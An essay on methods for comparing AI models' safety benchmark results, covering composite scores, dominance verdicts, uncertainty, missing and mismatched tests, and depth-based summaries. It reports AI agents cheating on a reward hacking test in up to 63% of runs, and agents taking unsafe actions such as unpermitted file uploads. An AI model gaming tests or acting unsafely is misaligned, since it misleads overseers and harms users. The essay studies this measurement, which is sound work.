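Artificial Analysis makes its composite easier to defend by limiting what goes into it. The first version of the index leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where context matters a lot. People are more likely to agree on weights for what remains. But "safety" in the index's name then means something narrower than many readers will assume.

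The main argument against a composite score is that the publisher's weights can decide the order. Suppose model X refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model Y refuses 85% and answers 95%. With a weighted average, Y leads by 88.3 to 86.7 if refusals count twice as much as answers. If they count three times as much, X leads by 88.8 to 87.5. Both weightings favour refusals, so we can't choose between them just by arguing that the harms are severe.

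Publishers also change their weights. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised a different composite, its Decision Index, which measures how well models choose answers and extract facts. It cut one test's weight from 25% to 10%, cut two others from 25% to 15%, and dropped a fourth because its scores were too close to the maximum. It had good reasons, such as making the index harder to game. But the top three models are within a point of each other, so another reasonable set of weights might well reorder them.

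The same announcement uses a Pareto frontier to compare models on quality and cost. It lists three models on the frontier, costing $14, $68 and $102 per million tasks, and leaves buyers to choose how much to pay for a higher score. A frontier would suit the rates of unnecessary refusals and harmful answers just as well, since buyers also differ in how much of the first they will accept to reduce the second.

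Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared composites and partial orders as ways of evaluating computer-generated text. They advise people to first decide whether they need to know the size of the differences and whether they need every pair ranked, and they recommend a composite if people need both. Publishers of safety results rarely know what their readers need, which is a reason to publish the separate scores even when they also publish a composite.

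### What a complete comparison contains

A publisher that wants readers to be able to check every claim can provide five things:

1. The criteria, their directions and the margins, with proof that the publisher fixed them before testing.
2. The full table of scores, with the number of prompts and the uncertainty for each score.
3. A verdict for every pair: dominates, dominated, tied, incomparable or unresolved.
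4. A Hasse diagram of the dominance verdicts.
5. For each incomparable pair, which model does better on which criteria, and by how much.

Uncertainty is easy to leave out of a comparison, and including it often changes the result. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs on Gray Swan's reward hacking test, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0% is just outside that interval, but it is uncertain too, so the difference between the two models is less certain than it looks.

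The grid below applies these verdicts to the November 2025 AIR-Bench table. It again assumes that the four domains have equal numbers of pass-or-fail prompts, and that differences of up to 0.01 don't matter. This margin is only an illustration, since nobody fixed one in advance. Each pair is tested on its own at the 5% level. A plus means that the row model dominates the column model, a minus means that the column model dominates the row model, I means incomparable, and U means unresolved.

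| | Claude | GPT-5 | Qwen3 | Gemini | Llama 4 | GLM | Grok-4 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | | I | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| GPT-5 | I | | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| Qwen3 | − | − | | U | + | + | + | + |
| Gemini | − | − | U | | I | + | + | + |
| Llama 4 | − | − | − | I | | + | + | + |
| GLM | − | − | − | − | − | | U | U |
| Grok-4 | − | − | − | − | − | U | | U |
| R1 | − | − | − | − | − | U | U | |

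The raw scores gave 23 dominance pairs and 5 incomparable pairs. With uncertainty included, there are 22 dominance pairs, 2 incomparable pairs and 4 unresolved pairs. Three of the originally incomparable pairs become unresolved because they depend on leads of 0.01 to 0.03 that could be sampling error. GLM's dominance over R1 also becomes unresolved, because its lead of 0.01 on system and operational risks is too small to rule out a real deficit larger than the margin. Correcting for testing 28 pairs at once would leave more pairs unresolved.

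An ordinary Hasse diagram would show incomparable and unresolved pairs the same way, because neither has a downward path. A dashed line between unresolved models would show readers where more testing could add a verdict. The publisher should also check that the data support every verdict that a path implies, because dominance within a margin isn't always transitive. Here the data support them all, and 11 solid lines represent all 22 dominance pairs.

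#### A sample entry

An entry for an incomparable pair could read like this:

Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are incomparable on the four domains of AIR-Bench 2024. GPT-5 scored 17 percentage points higher on system and operational risks (range 15 to 19). Claude scored 5 points higher on content risks (2 to 8) and 2 points higher on societal risks (0 to 4), but the societal difference is too small to establish a lead above the 1-point margin. Both scored 95% on legal and rights-related risks, where the true difference could be up to 2 points either way. The test consists of single requests that a model should refuse, and doesn't cover harmless requests or long conversations.

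The ranges include a correction for testing four criteria. For readers who already know their priorities, the publisher could add the weights at which the models' ranking by weighted average changes.

### "No worse on these ten tests" and "safer"

If model A dominates model B on ten tests, the publisher can write, "A did no worse than B on these ten tests, within the stated margins, and better on at least one." Anyone with the data can check this claim. Writing "A is safer than B" would also imply that the tests cover the harms that matter and that the scores predict how the models behave in use.

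Some publishers already limit what they claim about a model's safety. MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades AI systems on its AILuminate safety benchmark. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that a good grade means a system poses no more risk than a reference group of available models within the tested scope, not that it is risk-free.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) lists which claims its testing tool, SimpleAudit, supports. In SimpleAudit, one AI model plays a user and another judges how the tested model responds. The results can support claims about which of two models scored higher, in which categories the difference lies, and whether their rates of critical failure differ. They can't show that a model is safe in general, that the test covered every hazard, or that an organisation should deploy the model.

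When Gautam and colleagues compared two models for use in Norwegian public services, which one was safer depended on the category of scenario and the measure of risk. They conclude that evaluators should report the scores, differences, critical failure rates and uncertainty together, along with the models that played the user and the judge, instead of reducing them to a ranking. Naming the judge matters because the smallest judge they tried rated 44% of severe failures as minor or as passes.

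### Missing tests

The grid of verdicts requires a score for every model on every test, and some scores are often missing. Gray Swan has results for 54 models on chemical misuse but only 20 on reward hacking. The 54 models form 1,431 pairs, of which at most 190 can be compared on both tests.

A natural workaround is to compare each pair on whatever tests they share. This can produce a cycle:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
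|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | not tested | 0.70 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.90 | not tested |
| C | not tested | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Models A and B share only test 1, where A is ahead. B and C share only test 2, where B is ahead. C and A share only test 3, where C is ahead. If we counted each lead as dominance, A would dominate B, B would dominate C, and C would dominate A.

This result can't occur with complete scores, because dominance is transitive. At most one of the three verdicts could hold. If A dominated B and B dominated C, A would also dominate C, but A is behind C on test 3. The same reasoning rules out the other combinations.

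Incomplete scores still support some conclusions. If A leads on one shared test and B leads on another, they are incomparable whatever the missing scores turn out to be. If A leads on every shared test, B can't dominate A, but A may or may not dominate B. In that case, the publisher should mark the pair as unresolved and name the missing tests. If the publisher filled the gaps with estimates, such as a model's average on its other tests, the verdict would depend on a guess about how unevenly the model performs across tests, which is what a dominance comparison is meant to detect.

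A publisher can avoid cycles by choosing one set of tests and including only the models with scores on all of them. Gray Swan's data could support one order for the models with scores on both chemical and biological misuse, and a smaller one for those that also have reward hacking scores. Readers could then use the order that covers more models or the one that covers more risks.

Running the missing tests is better still. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) describes a standard set of five benchmarks covering social bias, plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks, borderline requests and attempts to draw out harmful behaviour. With a small common set like this, publishers can compare every pair of models on the same criteria and report further tests separately.

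### Scores from different test conditions

Two models with scores on the same test may still not be comparable, because the testers ran it differently. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *SameFact* how much the test conditions can matter. They wrote 300 pairs of situations in which an AI agent might take some action, such as uploading a file. The situations in a pair differ only in one fact that determines whether the action is safe, such as whether a policy permits the upload.

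They then measured how strongly that fact affected six models under three conditions. In the first, the model judged whether to allow or block the action. In the second, it had to either take the action or stop. In the third, it could also choose a different action. The table shows the effect of the safety fact in percentage points, and higher is better:

| Model | Judge the action | Take it or stop | Free choice of action |
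|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |

GLM ranks third when it judges actions, blocking 59% of the unsafe ones, but last when it chooses actions freely, taking 98% of them.

MiniMax does better than GLM under all three conditions. But if one evaluator published GLM's score as a judge (58.8) and another published MiniMax's score with a free choice (40.1), a reader who compared the two scores would conclude that GLM was safer. Mixing conditions can therefore reverse a comparison even when one model does better under every condition.

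Giving each condition its own column fixes this. Of the 15 pairs, 10 then show dominance, and Qwen3.8-27B dominates all five other models. The remaining five pairs are incomparable, which reflects that some models recognise unsafe actions better than they avoid them.

Grynets and colleagues build this rule into their software for choosing business models. The software stores each measurement with its context and test plan, and blocks comparisons between values from different contexts. A result from one context may not hold in another. Grynets and colleagues found that the same configuration change improved a model's classification of user requests by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, worsened it by 3.4 points in a second and had no effect in a third.

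Small changes in the test set-up may affect two models equally, so that their order stays the same. Gautam and colleagues found that reliable judges often disagreed about the exact severity of a failure but mostly agreed on which model did better. Changing the model that played the user mattered more, because it altered the differences between the tested models. Gautam and colleagues treat any change of set-up as a new measuring instrument, which seems the right default until someone shows that the change doesn't matter.

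Comparison is harder when the models come with different protections. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models locally without separate safety filters, because a motivated attacker could do the same. This fairly compares what an attacker can get from each release, but the results reflect the protections as well as the models, and could mislead a company that plans to run an open model behind its own filters.

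### Summarising many partial orders

Separate columns for every condition can produce a very large table. A publisher might instead work out one dominance order per condition. Suppose it tests models A, B and C on several criteria in ten languages, and finds four different orders:

| Order | Dominance verdicts | Languages | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | A over B, A over C | 4 | 0.88 |
| X | A over B, A over C, B over C | 3 | 0.65 |
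| Y | A over C, B over C | 2 | 0.76 |
| Z | C over B | 1 | 0.53 |

Keeping only the verdicts that hold in all ten languages would leave none, because Z shares no verdict with the others. The last column comes from a depth function, which measures how central each order is among those in the data.

*Union-Free Generic Depth for Non-Standard Data* (Blocher and Schollmeyer, 2024) explains the idea of depth with points on a map. If you draw many triangles with randomly chosen data points as corners, a point near the middle of the data will be inside many of them, and an outlying point will be inside few. A point's depth is the share of triangles that contain it.

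For partial orders, small groups of orders replace the triangles. An order is inside a group if it includes every verdict that all members share, and each of its verdicts appears in at least one member. For example, X is inside the group of W and Y because it includes "A over C", which W and Y share, and each of its other two verdicts appears in W or Y.

The method uses only groups that cover some order besides their own members and that can't be replaced by smaller groups covering the same orders. In the example, four pairs qualify. The number of ways to draw each pair is the product of the numbers of languages for its two orders: 8 for W and Y, 4 for W and Z, 3 for X and Z, and 2 for Y and Z, or 17 in total. Every pair except Y and Z covers W, so W's depth is 15/17, or 0.88.

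A more frequent order can have a lower depth. X occurs in three languages and Y in two, but X has the lower depth because it ranks every pair, so fewer groups support all of its verdicts. The order with the highest depth contains only the verdict "A over C". No language produced this order, but it is inside all four pairs, so its depth is 1. It is a sensible summary because A dominates C in nine of the ten languages and the other verdicts are much less consistent.

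Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, used depth to compare three algorithms for training neural networks on eight tasks, by speed and final error. The most central order had a depth of 0.65 and ranked all three. The most outlying order had a depth of 0.29 and came from the task of training a model on the text of *War and Peace*, where the simplest algorithm beat two improved versions of itself. They suggest that a benchmark's designer might remove such a task if it doesn't fit the benchmark's purpose. With safety tests, an outlying order deserves investigation before the test is removed, because it may come from the one language in which a generally safe model fails.

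The most central order, the one with the highest depth, can leave every pair incomparable. Garces Arias and colleagues compared four ways of generating text on 1,314 prompts, using three measures of quality. The order with the highest depth, 0.977, ranked none of the four above another. A Bradley-Terry model, a common method for turning pairwise wins into a ranking, put the same four in a complete order. The researchers had chosen these four because they were at the top of that ranking, where dominance is usually rare. They limited the depth analysis to four of the 354 methods because the calculation is slow. In the worst case, each additional order doubles the work.

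### Readers who simplify the results themselves

One objection to reporting all this detail is that readers will average the columns anyway, perhaps with worse weights than an expert would choose. A little evidence from news coverage suggests a different problem: writers emphasize one column, which gives it all the weight and is more extreme than averaging. Faisal's headline about Gray Swan's tracker is about cheating, one of 17 benchmarks. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, also leads with cheating. Faisal does mention further down that the order changes on prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads), where Google's newest models were among the strongest.

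Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, summarises the results by type of model instead, and the headline claim is that open models do worst. But in Faisal's figures for the cheating test, the four open-weight models cheated in 17% to 44% of runs, while Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 51% and 63%. The claim may hold on average or on other tests, but it doesn't hold for every pair of models on this one.

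Three headlines are weak evidence, and journalists looking for a story may read a table differently from a hospital choosing a model. A better study would show buyers the same results in three formats (a ranking, a table and a set of verdicts) and ask which models they consider safer and why.

Readers who average a table at least choose their own weights and can see the columns they are averaging. The publisher can make this safer by writing the short summary itself, such as "GPT-5 and Claude each dominate the other six models, and neither dominates the other." If it expects readers to want a single number, it can print one next to the verdicts, with the weights and a list of the incomparable pairs whose order depends on those weights. For the November 2025 table, with equal weights, that list would have two entries, GPT-5 above Claude and Gemini above Llama 4.
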